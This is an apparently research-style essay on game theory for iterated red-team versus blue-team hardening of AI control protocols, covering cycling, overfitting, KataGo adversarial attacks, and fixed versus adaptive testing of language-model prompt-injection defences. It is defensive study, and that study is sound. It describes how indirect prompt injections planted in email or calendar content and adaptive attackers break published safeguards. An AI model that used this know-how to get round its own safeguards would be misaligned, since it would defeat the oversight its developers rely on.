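# Cycling and Overfitting in Iterated Red-Team versus Blue-Team Control Games

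## Writing the contest down as a game

A control protocol is a safeguard meant to limit the harm that an untrusted AI system can do. Developers often harden these safeguards in rounds. In each round, a red team, the attacker, updates its attack to find ways to make the safeguard fail, and a blue team, the defender, then updates the safeguard to repair it. The next round starts with the repaired version. Either team may consist of people, a trained model, or people working with a model.

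Ordinary computer security has the same loop. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) is about a web browser in which an AI agent reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to train an automated attacker against this agent, and patches the weaknesses the attacker finds. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it continuously trains updated agents against its best automated attacker and prioritizes the attacks that currently succeed.

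Such a loop can fail in at least two ways. In cycling, the two sides keep returning to strategies they have already tried, without lasting gain. In overfitting, the defender does well against the attackers it met in training but badly against new ones. Both failures are hard to notice from inside the loop because each side mostly faces its current opponent. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to define exactly what a good defence would be, and so to tell when a loop is not producing one.

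### Strategies, payoffs and an example

A pure strategy is one complete way of playing. For the attacker it is a method of attack, and for the defender it is a finished version of the safeguard. The payoff here is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves its goal. The attacker wants it high and the defender wants it low. A game is zero-sum when whatever one side gains the other loses, so the two payoffs always add up to zero.

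The exact version needs only a table. In the definition that von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, gives, a zero-sum game is a matrix of numbers. The row player picks a row, the column player picks a column at the same time, and the column player pays the row player the entry where they meet. With the attacker as row player and the defender as column player, a small constructed example looks like this:

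| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| A2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Defences D1, D2 and D3 are specialists. Each stops one attack almost every time, stops another half the time, and lets the third through nine times in ten. D4 is a generalist that lets each attack through one time in four. For every attack, one of the specialists does better than D4: D1 against A1, D2 against A2, and D3 against A3.

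### Best responses, mixtures and equilibrium

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent. The attacker's best response to D1 is A2, which succeeds at a rate of 0.9. Suppose the blue team has not yet found D4. Then no pair of one attack and one defence is stable. The attacker can reach 0.9 against any specialist and the defender can hold any attack to 0.1, so in every pair at least one side would do better by switching.

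A player can escape this by being unpredictable. A player using a mixed strategy picks among several pure strategies with fixed probabilities, as when a defence system picks D1, D2 or D3 at random for each attempt. Formally, the attacker's mixed strategy is a list y of non-negative numbers that sum to one, with one number for each row of the table M, and the defender's is a similar list x with one number for each column. The expected payoff u(y, x) is the average of the entries of M, each weighted by the probability that its row and column are chosen together, or yᵀMx in matrix notation.

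A best response to a mixture x is any y that maximizes u(y, x). An average can never exceed its largest term, so the attacker gets at least as much from the best single row as from any mixture of rows. A team can therefore learn how badly a mixed defence can do against the known attacks by trying them one at a time, without searching through combinations.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. In a zero-sum game, (y, x) is an equilibrium if u(y′, x) ≤ u(y, x) ≤ u(y, x′) for every alternative attacker strategy y′ and defender strategy x′. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if the players may mix. He also showed that the equilibria of a two-person zero-sum game are interchangeable, meaning that any equilibrium strategy for one side forms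 an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. A blue team therefore does not have to guess which equilibrium its opponent is playing.

### The value of the game

A cautious defender judges each option by its worst case. With the three specialists and no mixing, that worst case is 0.9 for every option. A cautious attacker limited to a single attack can count on only 0.1. Where the outcome falls between 0.1 and 0.9 depends on which side outguesses the other.

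Mixing closes the gap. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that the lowest worst case the defender can secure by mixing equals the highest worst case the attacker can secure by mixing:

max over y of (min over x of u(y, x)) = v = min over x of (max over y of u(y, x))

The value of the game, v, is the attack success rate at equilibrium. A defender who plays an equilibrium strategy holds every attack in the table to an expected success rate of v or less, and an attacker who plays one gets at least v against every defence. Both strategies can be found by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. The defender's program finds the probabilities x and the smallest number v such that no row's expected success rate exceeds v.

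The example can be solved by hand, starting with only D1, D2 and D3. If the defender plays each with probability one third, attack A1 succeeds at a rate of (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.5, and so do A2 and A3. If the attacker plays each attack with probability one third, the success rate against each specialist is also 0.5. The defender can therefore hold the success rate to at most 0.5 and the attacker can secure at least 0.5, so the value of the game is 0.5. These even mixtures are the only equilibrium, because any other mixture lets the opponent improve on 0.5.

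With D4 added, the value of the game is 0.25. The defender guarantees 0.25 against every attack by playing D4 alone, and can do no better because the attacker's even mixture still takes 0.5 from each specialist and 0.25 from D4. The defender's equilibrium strategy is now D4 alone, since any weight on the specialists raises the worst case. The value is unique, but the equilibrium strategies need not be, and here the attacker has many. For example, half A1 and half A2 does as well as the even mixture, because it takes at least 0.3 from every specialist.

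The comparison also shows that the value depends on which strategies the teams have found. The attacks were the same in both calculations, but the value halved because the blue team found one more defence. A new attack that beat D4 could push it up again. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, point out that many games of practical interest are too large to write out as a table, and they call a game played with only some of the available strategies a restricted game. The table that a hardening loop builds up is a restricted game, so its value carries over to the full contest only as far as the teams' search was thorough. The same caution applies to exploitability, which is how much worse than the value a strategy does against its best-responding opponent.

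### Charging for false alarms

A defence that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero, so it would win a game scored on that rate alone, even though it would be useless. The teams therefore have to agree before the first round how to penalise the defender for false alarms and for other lost usefulness, such as legitimate tasks that the safeguard refuses or slows down. The trade-off between security and usefulness is a general one. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) considers a defender who has to set an anomaly detector's threshold, and starts from the observation that fewer false alarms typically mean a larger attack impact, and vice versa.

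One solution is a price. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2012), in *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game*, let a defender choose how many hits on a file server it takes before an intruder counts as a spy and not as a mere spammer. A threshold of zero, which classifies everybody as a spy, is among the options. It never misses a spy, but it also pays the largest false-alarm penalty. The same authors use a more general form of the penalty in a later model, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*. Carried over to attack success rates, it makes the defender's total loss

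attack success rate + k × false-alarm rate, where k = c × (1 − p)/p

Here p is the share of cases that are attacks, and c is the harm from one false alarm relative to the harm from a successful attack. The fraction matters a lot when attacks are rare. If one case in a thousand is an attack, k is about 1 even when a false alarm does only a thousandth as much harm as a successful attack.

Suppose that the specialists raise a false alarm in 2% of legitimate cases, D4 in 10%, and a block-everything defence in all of them. With k = 1, the defender's loss is 0.52 for the even mixture of specialists, 0.35 for D4, and 1 for blocking everything, so D4 remains the best choice. Blocking everything is best if k is below about 0.28, and the even mixture is best if k is above about 3.1. The value of k can therefore determine which of the sensible defences is best, as well as rule out blocking everything.

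The game is no longer zero-sum once it includes a penalty for false alarms, because the attacker does not gain what the defender loses to them. The penalty depends only on the defender's choice, so it adds the same amount to every entry in a column and does not change how the attacker ranks the rows. Dritsoula and her co-authors call such games "almost zero-sum", and a team can add the penalties to the columns and solve the table as before. Setting p, the probability that the system will attack, is harder because it is usually unknown for an untrusted AI system.

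The alternative is to limit the false-alarm rate, which does not require that probability. In one version of the game in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019), the defender may use only decision rules whose false-alarm probability stays at or below a fixed ceiling. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) combines such a ceiling with a zero-sum payoff, the missed-detection rate, which the attacker maximizes and the defender minimizes. In the example, a 10% ceiling allows all four defences but rules out blocking everything, and the value is 0.25. A 5% ceiling on each defence rules out D4, and the value returns to 0.5. If the 5% ceiling applies instead to the average over the defender's mixture, the defender can use D4 with probability up to 3/8, and the value is about 0.41.

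For a hardening loop, the limit is probably the better default because the payoff remains a plain attack success rate, which anyone can compare across rounds. This works only if the limit stays fixed. If it rises, the attack success rate may fall only because the safeguard blocks more of everything.

### What the attacker sees before it moves

The remaining choice is how much the attacker knows about the defence. It may know nothing, know the probabilities with which the defender mixes, or know which defence it is actually facing. Von Stengel's definition of a mixed strategy allows an opponent to learn the probabilities in advance, but never the result of the draw. The example shows how much this distinction matters.

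| What the players know | D1 to D3 only | With D4 |
|---|---|---|
| The defender sees the attack before choosing | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neither sees the other's choice, or the attacker knows only the probabilities | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The attacker sees the defence before choosing | 0.9 | 0.25 |

In a zero-sum game, the defender loses nothing by revealing the probabilities, because the equilibrium mixture already allows for the attacker's best response. But the outcome of the draw must stay hidden, since an even mixture of specialists has a value of 0.5 only if the attacker cannot tell which specialist was drawn. D4 is a generalist and requires no draw, which is a practical advantage that its success rate alone does not reflect.

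Security researchers have studied the same choice in physical settings. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) compares simultaneous play with the Stackelberg model, in which a leader commits to a mixed strategy and a follower responds after observing it. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used the Stackelberg model to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols, which an attacker can watch for weeks. Undercover officers are harder to observe, so simultaneous play may be a more accurate model for them. For finite two-person zero-sum games, the two models give the same answer.

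Outside zero-sum games, committing to a strategy first can give a different result from moving simultaneously. In a two-by-two example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the row player earns 1 at the only equilibrium of simultaneous play. If it openly commits to playing its two options with equal probability, the column player switches and the row player earns 2.5. A penalty for false alarms does not by itself create this difference. In the 2012 game of Dritsoula and her co-authors, the defender's equilibrium strategy is also the one that does best against an attacker who best-responds to it. But if the attacker has penalties or aims of its own that the defender does not share, the teams need to state the order of moves explicitly.

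In practice, speed can determine which side moves first. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the side which updates more slowly is in effect the leader. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can fit their messages to it. If the filter retrains every couple of hours and the spammers adapt once a week, the spammers have to plan for the filter's reaction. A safeguard that will run unchanged for a long time is like the slow filter, so its makers should score it against an attacker who moves second. A hardening loop can easily score it as if the defender moved second. With only the specialists available, a blue team that tests its newest repair against the attack it has just studied will measure 0.1, but the red team's next update will measure 0.9 against the same defence.

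## Why training only against the latest opponent can go in circles

In the simplest hardening loop, the two teams take turns, and each plays a best response to the other's latest strategy alone. Starting from D1 in the example table, the loop runs like this:

| Round | New attack | Success rate before the repair | New defence | Success rate after the repair | Worst case of the new defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
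| 1 | A2 | 0.9 | D2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | A3 | 0.9 | D3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | A1 | 0.9 | D1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

After three rounds the blue team is back at D1, and round 4 repeats round 1. Every repair cuts the attack success rate from 0.9 to 0.1. A team that records only the rates before and after each repair therefore sees every repair succeed, even though the worst-case rate stays at 0.9 throughout.

The blue team never picks D4, even though it would hold every attack to 0.25, because a specialist always does better against the latest attack. Starting from D4 does not prevent the cycle, because the first repair replaces it with a specialist.

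### How often the loop settles down

If a table is finite and every strategy has a single best response, alternating best responses must eventually return to a strategy already used, and from then on they repeat. They either go round a cycle or stop at a pure equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which each side plays a single strategy. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, studied how often each happens when the payoffs are random. For a zero-sum table with n strategies on each side, the expected number of pure equilibria is (n!)²/(2n − 1)!, a formula they take from earlier work. This is 0.3 for three strategies a side and about 0.0001 for ten, so in a large random table alternating best responses almost always cycle. The length of the longest cycle typically grows only with the square root of n. With 10,000 strategies on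 each side, the teams would end up cycling through a few hundred at most and never try the rest.

*Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2017) reports simulations of randomly generated games that varied in how far the two players' interests conflict. Cycles became more common as the conflict grew, and they predominated when the players had many moves, unless their interests were strongly aligned. Real attacks and defences are not random, however. A good repair often helps against several attacks at once, and such structure can make the training loop settle rather than cycle.

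Training against the latest opponent can fail to reach a good pure equilibrium even when one exists, as Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) showed in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. They studied adversarial training, a standard way of hardening image classifiers in which the attacker and the classifier take turns adapting to each other. The classifier in their model adds up weighted evidence from many features, and the attacker may shift each feature by up to a fixed amount. Some features carry such a weak signal that the attacker can make them point to the wrong answer. The classifier's best response is to flip the sign of its weights on these features, after which the attacker shifts them the other way. Balcan and colleagues proved that the weights never settle if there are enough such features and the training penalises large weights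 strongly enough. At the equilibrium, the classifier ignores these features.

In the same paper's test on artificial data, the classifier from the loop got every unaltered case right but every case wrong under attack. A classifier trained directly against the attacker's best response to it scored 70% in both conditions, the most that the one reliable feature allowed. In a second test, on telling handwritten zeros from ones, the loop did about as well as direct training when the classifier took only one training step per round. With more steps, the classifier adapted more completely to the latest attacker and did worse against the next one. Its accuracy under attack was 10% lower with two steps than with one, and almost 20% lower with three.

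### Strength and style

Game-playing AI has a version of this loop called self-play, in which a program trains against its own latest version. It works very well in chess and Go but can go in circles in other games. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explained the difference by splitting a game into two parts. A symmetric game is one in which both players choose from the same set of strategies. Let φ(v, w) be the probability that v beats w, minus one half, so that φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). They proved that every such game has the form

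φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w)

Here f(v) is a strength rating, equal to v's average score against all opponents. The rating difference is the transitive part of the game. The remainder, c(v, w), is the cyclic part. It averages to zero across each player's opponents, so a player's gains from it against some opponents are offset by losses against others.

Suppose that X beats Y in 90% of games, Y beats Z in 90%, and Z beats X in 60%. The ratings are 0.1 for X, 0 for Y and −0.1 for Z, and the cyclic part adds 0.3 for X against Y, for Y against Z, and for Z against X. Z has the lowest rating but still beats X, the highest-rated player. If the cyclic part were only 0.1, X would beat Y in 70% of games and Z in 60%, and Y would beat Z in 70%, so the order would be X, Y, Z. A cyclic part produces a cycle only when it is large enough to outweigh the difference in ratings.

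In a purely transitive game, a strategy beats every opponent with a lower rating, so one that beats the strongest opponent so far also beats all the earlier ones. Self-play relies on this property. Purely cyclic games lack it, so beating the latest opponent in one is no evidence of overall progress.

The simplest cyclic case is the disc game. Each player picks a point in a disc, and the score of v against w is v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. A point beats every point less than half a turn ahead of it anticlockwise, except the centre. The best response to any point other than the centre is on the edge of the disc, a quarter-turn behind that point. A player who starts on the edge and keeps best-responding to its own last choice returns to its starting point after four moves. The centre ties with every point and is the equilibrium, but it is never the best response to any other point. It has the same role as D4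 in the example table.

Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) showed in *Disc Game Dynamics* that sums of disc games can represent or closely approximate essentially any symmetric zero-sum game. They also found that circling does not require abrupt changes of strategy, because a population can circle indefinitely in a standard model of evolution where successful strategies gradually become more common.

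A single rating can also mislead when there is no cycle. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) constructed games in which the players have a clear order but the Elo rating, the standard measure of strength in chess, gets it wrong. For example, if player 1 beats players 2 and 3 in 55% of games each, and player 2 beats player 3 in 95%, then player 2 has the higher average score and Elo rating, even though player 1 usually beats both of the others. The formula of Balduzzi and colleagues would count this mismatch as cyclic, although there is no cycle. A large cyclic part is therefore a reason to look for cycles, but not proof that they exist.

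Bertrand and colleagues instead extracted the largest disc game from a table of results. A disc game is fully cyclic if the players' points surround the centre, and fully transitive if they all lie to one side of it. They applied the method to more than 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. For chess, the largest disc game was fully transitive once they kept only pairs of players who had met more than 80 times. StarCraft II was also mostly transitive, but less clearly, even for pairs with more than 200 games.

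### When the two sides have different strategies

Balduzzi and colleagues' theorem does not cover games in which the two players choose from different sets of strategies, as an attacker and a defender do. A standard solution is to have each player take each role once. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) uses this method for board games in which one side moves first. A strategy is then one attack and one defence, and its score is the success rate of its attack minus that of the opponent's attack. In the example, the pair (A2, D2) beats (A1, D1), (A3, D3) beats (A2, D2), and (A1, D1) beats (A3, D3), each by 0.4.

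Applying the split to this two-role game and translating the result back gives a simple formula for the original table:

attack success rate = overall average + strength of the attack + weakness of the defence + interaction

An attack's strength is its row's average minus the overall average, and a defence's weakness is its column's average minus the overall average. The interaction is what remains of each entry after subtracting the overall average, the attack's strength and the defence's weakness, and there are no cycles without it.

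All three attacks in the example are equally strong. Their average success rate is 0.5 against each specialist and 0.25 against D4, so D4 is the stronger defence overall by 0.25. But a specialist gains 0.4 from the interaction against the attack it was built for, which outweighs D4's advantage. If the attacks' success rates against each specialist were instead 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the gain would be only 0.2. D4 would then be the best response to every attack, and the loop would find it in the first round and stay there. Whether the loop cycles depends on how the gain from specialising compares with the differences in overall strength. Both quantities are calculated from averages over the strategies in the table, so adding many near-copies of one attack would change them.

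### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is strength and width is the amount of cyclic behaviour among strategies of about the same strength. Players stay interested if practice pays off, which requires a strong transitive part, and if several styles of play counter one another, which requires a cyclic part. The shape narrows towards the upper end because style is supposed to matter less among very strong players, and towards the bottom because few strategies lose to everything.

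"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the cycles in such games can be extremely long. Its theorem applies to any game in which each player can pass n bits of information to the other through ordinary moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. For any pattern of wins and losses among 2ⁿ strategies, such a game contains a set of strategies that produces it. One possible pattern is a single cycle through all 2ⁿ strategies. In the strategies the proof constructs, each player uses the opening moves to send an identification number, reads the opponent's number, and then wins or loses on purpose as the pattern requires. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

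Players who sometimes lose on purpose are weak, so these cycles belong in the middle of the spinning top. The theorem proves that long cycles exist, but not that they become rarer as players improve. A separate calculation for tic-tac-toe supports that second claim. When Czarnecki and colleagues considered only players who search a given number of moves ahead, the cycle length guaranteed by the theorem fell rapidly as the search deepened.

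To measure the shape, they computed an equilibrium mixture over all the strategies in a game, removed the strategies in that mixture and called them the top layer, then repeated the process with the rest. A large layer means the equilibrium at that level mixes many strategies. They did this for small versions of Hex, Go (two board sizes) and Quoridor (two board sizes), for tic-tac-toe and a variant in which completing a line loses, for Connect Four, and for StarCraft II. In all nine cases, the layers were largest at middling strength.

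Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 players for each of the eight board games, using search programs of varying depth, including some that tried to lose. For StarCraft II, they used 900 agents that DeepMind had trained for AlphaStar. The researchers caution that the StarCraft II sample partly reflects the training process. DeepMind trained later agents to beat earlier ones, so the earliest agents look as if they were trying to lose.

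In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) looked for the same shape in more than 10,000 records of people playing Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, online. They grouped the players into bands by Elo rating and compared the bands. The layers were again largest at middle ratings, and three-way cycles were most common among bands with average win rates between 0.4 and 0.6.

This support is weaker than it seems. For pairs of bands with no recorded games, Li and colleagues used the results predicted by Elo ratings, and such predictions never contain a cycle. The peak in three-way cycles is also partly arithmetic. A band can belong to such a cycle only if it beats one of the other two bands and loses to the other, so a band that beats nearly every other band belongs to few cycles in any game. Li and colleagues also report a cycle among three successive versions of a self-play program, with win rates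 of 0.62, 0.54 and 0.63, although their text misstates one of the pairings. They played at least 100 games per pair, but a rate of 0.54 over 100 games could easily be chance.

### Which safeguards are likely to cycle

There is little evidence that a contest over a safeguard has the same shape. If it did, cycling would fade as both teams improved. But the hypothesis is about games that people play for fun, which people choose because they reward practice, and the contest between an attacker and a safeguard was not chosen for that reason.

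The exceptions that Czarnecki and colleagues found also closely resemble security problems. One is Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide a fixed budget among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each field. Its layers keep growing as the players get stronger, because a predictable allocation is easy to beat and the best players have to mix over more and more allocations. A defender who divides a limited budget among possible points of attack has a similar problem.

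Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play on a version of Blotto with three areas and ten coins. The final agent from self-play did worse than the collections of agents produced by three methods that train against mixtures of earlier agents. But the collection of all the agents that self-play had produced slightly outperformed two of those three collections. This suggests that self-play had found useful strategies and that much of the final agent's weakness came from discarding them.

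A small inspection problem shows how a limited budget produces cycles. Suppose an attack can come through any of three channels, and succeeds with probability 0.9 if the channel is unchecked and 0.1 if it is checked.

| Channels the defender can check | Worst case of a fixed choice | Value of the game if the defender mixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If a blue team has only one or two checks and always covers the channel of the latest attack, it will keep moving its checks, because the red team can always switch to an uncovered channel. Adding a second check greatly improves the defense if the blue team places its checks at random, but doesn't improve the worst case if it doesn't randomize. The cycle ends only with a third check, which leaves no channel uncovered.

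A defender with limited capacity can have the same difficulty even without an explicit budget. The cycle among D1, D2 and D3 depends on the blue team being able to run only one specialist at a time, for example because each is a differently trained version of the same model. If the team could run all three and block whatever any of them blocks, no attack would succeed more than one time in ten. At the 2% false-alarm rate assumed earlier for each specialist, the combination would raise false alarms in at most 6% of legitimate cases. Because repairs would accumulate, each new defence would be at least as good as the previous one against every known attack.

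Whether the game cycles can therefore depend on the limit on false alarms. The 5% ceiling that rules out D4 allows any two specialists together, but not necessarily all three. If it doesn't allow all three, the blue team has to drop one specialist to add another, and the game cycles again, although the worst case is now at most 0.5.

The results of Balcan and colleagues suggest that cycling also depends on how much of the evidence the attacker controls. A defence that relies on signals the attacker can reverse has to keep changing how it interprets them. Relying on signals the attacker can only weaken may catch fewer attacks at first, but the defence can interpret them the same way every round.

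An attack-defence game is thus likely to be mostly transitive when repairs accumulate, the defender can cover every route at once, and the safeguard relies on evidence that the attacker cannot reverse. Many safeguards will only partly meet these conditions. Until a team has tested its saved attackers and defenders against one another, it is safer to assume that its training loop can cycle.

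## When a defence has learned only the attacks it has met

A training loop that never cycles can still produce a bad defence. Suppose the blue team runs D1, D2 and D3 together, which holds every known attack to one success in ten, and the loop settles. The red team then finds a new attack, A4:

| | D1 to D3 combined | D4 |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 or A3 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| A4 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

The combined defence is overfitted. Replaying saved attacks usually exposes cycling, because a defence that has gone in a circle is weak against at least one of them, but it cannot expose overfitting, because an overfitted defence still stops them all. Here, replaying A1 to A3 would make the combined defence look better than D4, although the combined defence's worst case is now 0.9 and D4's is 0.25.

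### How a defence comes to rely on accidents

Training adjusts a defence to whatever features separate the attacks in its data from normal behaviour. Some of these features relate to the harm and others only reflect how the red team happened to work, but the training procedure doesn't favour the first kind.

Suppose a red team writes all its attacks with one program, and 98% of them contain a turn of phrase that occurs in 1% of legitimate cases. A real sign of harm, such as an attempt to send data outside the organisation, occurs in 90% of the attacks and 5% of legitimate cases. A second program later writes attacks with the same aim but without that turn of phrase.

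| What the defence checks for | Known attacks missed | False alarms | New attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The turn of phrase | 2% | 1% | 99% |
| The sign of harm | 10% | 5% | 10% |

The phrase is better on both measures in the training data, so training will favour it. A 2% limit on false alarms would even rule out the sign of harm. Setting aside a random sample of the data for testing, the usual precaution in machine learning, does not help here because the sample comes from the same program, so 98% of it contains the phrase.

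### The Go experiments

The most detailed record of this failure comes from the board game Go. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, chose Go because a robust defence ought to be easy to build there. The best programs play far better than people, the attacker can only make legal moves, and because the game is zero-sum, playing well does not fundamentally conflict with resisting attack.

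They studied KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program. In earlier work, several of the same researchers had trained an attacker that beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by exploiting its tendency to misjudge the safety of groups of stones that form a ring. The researchers call such attacks cyclic because of the group's shape, not because of any cycling over rounds. In those games, KataGo used 4,096 visits, a measure of how much it searches before each move. It is already superhuman at about 64 visits and gets stronger with more.

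KataGo's developer began repairing the weakness in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions typical of the attack. The repaired networks stopped the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against the December 2023 network. One won 91% of games at 512 visits with a new kind of exploit, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. Another won 65% at 4,096 visits with a variant of the cyclic attack.

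In February 2024 the developer added positions from both attackers to the training. Against the May 2024 network, the first attacker's win rate fell from 91% to 0% and the second's from 65% to 3%. Anyone who tested only with those two attackers would have concluded that the repair had worked. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned an older cyclic attacker against the May network, using less than 1% of the compute used to train the network. The new version won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

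These repairs came one at a time and relied on positions that people had chosen. The researchers also ran what they call iterated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, they trained the defender until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new defender. The defender played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

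The loop did not cycle. Given at least 16 visits, the final defender usually beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues put this down to the defender's training data, which still included games from all previous rounds. But three attackers that the defender had never met did much better:

| New attacker | Starting point | Computing, as a share of the defender's | Win rate against the final defender |
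|---|---|---|---|
| Next attacker in the loop | The previous round's attacker | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| First outside attacker | An early attacker that did not yet use the cyclic method | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Second outside attacker | The original cyclic attacker | 9% | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 |

The nine rounds did make the network harder to attack. The original attacker had won 97% of games at 4,096 visits against the undefended network, while the two outside attackers won almost none at that level against the defended one. But the training also weakened the network's play. With equal search, the defended network lost 66% of its games against the undefended network it had started from.

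All three attackers used the cyclic method. They differed in details such as the size and shape of the stones inside the ring, but Tseng and colleagues report that an amateur can defend against all of them virtually every time, and that someone who knows how to beat one almost certainly knows how to beat the rest. The defender seems to have learned the particular shapes it had met instead of the general rule.

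The defender also had little to learn from three of the nine rounds, because the attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 were so weak, even though training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Stopping any one fixed attack took little computing, so Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a fully robust Go program.

One possible explanation was the design of KataGo's neural network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging groups that fails for large ones. The researchers therefore trained a Go program on a transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. A fine-tuned cyclic attacker still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They suspect that self-play is the cause,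 because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its blind spots.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a better result for a design that combines both types of network. The design cut the original cyclic attacker's success from 70% to 24%, measured on 24 games from the earlier study. Because this test replays a known attack, it doesn't show how well a newly trained attacker would do. The result also complicates the suspicion about self-play, because both of the paper's networks had learned from the games of strong human players, and the conventional one was still vulnerable 70% of the time.

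### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test replays existing attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker works against the defence under test and changes methods until one succeeds or the budget runs out. Language-model safeguards show the same gap between fixed and adaptive tests as KataGo does.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but under adaptive attack the rate rose above 90% for most of the 12. For one defence, which its developers had trained on known attacks, the rate rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96% under adaptive attack. The researchers deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets, so the results show that the defences can fail but give little indication of how much effort it takes to break them.

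*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind found the gap in its own product. In these attacks, someone plants instructions in an email or other content that an AI agent will read. The company fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful attacks, each paired with a correct response. It then replayed 1,799 prompts with attacks that its researchers had developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

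Next, the researchers ran three automated attack methods from scratch against the new model in two settings. The fine-tuning data had included attacks through the email tool but none through the calendar tool.

| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
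| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell by about 47 percentage points for both tools, so on average the training carried over to a tool it had not covered. But an attacker can choose the best method available, so the highest success rate matters too. It fell by 46 points for email and by only 5 for the calendar.

A fixed test can also mislead a team that uses it to compare defences. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), researchers trained six defences for agents that learn by trial and reward. They ran 432 configurations of one attack method against each defence and picked the strongest 5% for each. The six selections had little in common. An attacker tuned to one defence may therefore be a weak test of another and make the second look better than it is.

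Such a difference can change which defence a team would choose. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of teaching a model to ignore planted instructions. Output training teaches the model to give the same answer with and without the planted text, while activation training teaches it to have matching internal states just before it starts to answer. On GPT-OSS-20B, one of the five models tested, output training did much better on a fixed benchmark, where attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 29.6% for activation training. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker on each defended model. The order reversed, and attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against output training and 37.0% against activation training. The fixed and adaptive figures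 come from different benchmarks, so the tasks may account for part of the reversal. Activation training also did better under adaptive attack on three of the other four models. On one of these three, Gemma-4-E4B-it, both defences had brought the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but neither withstood the adaptive attacker.

Adaptive tests can also make a weak defence look strong, because the attacker may have searched poorly. When Google DeepMind tried three attack methods against eight defences, the adaptive version did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 of the 24 cases. In the other eight, the fixed attacks, which were developed against the undefended model, worked better. A team should therefore run both kinds of test and treat the higher success rate as a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve.

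### Does broad training generalise?

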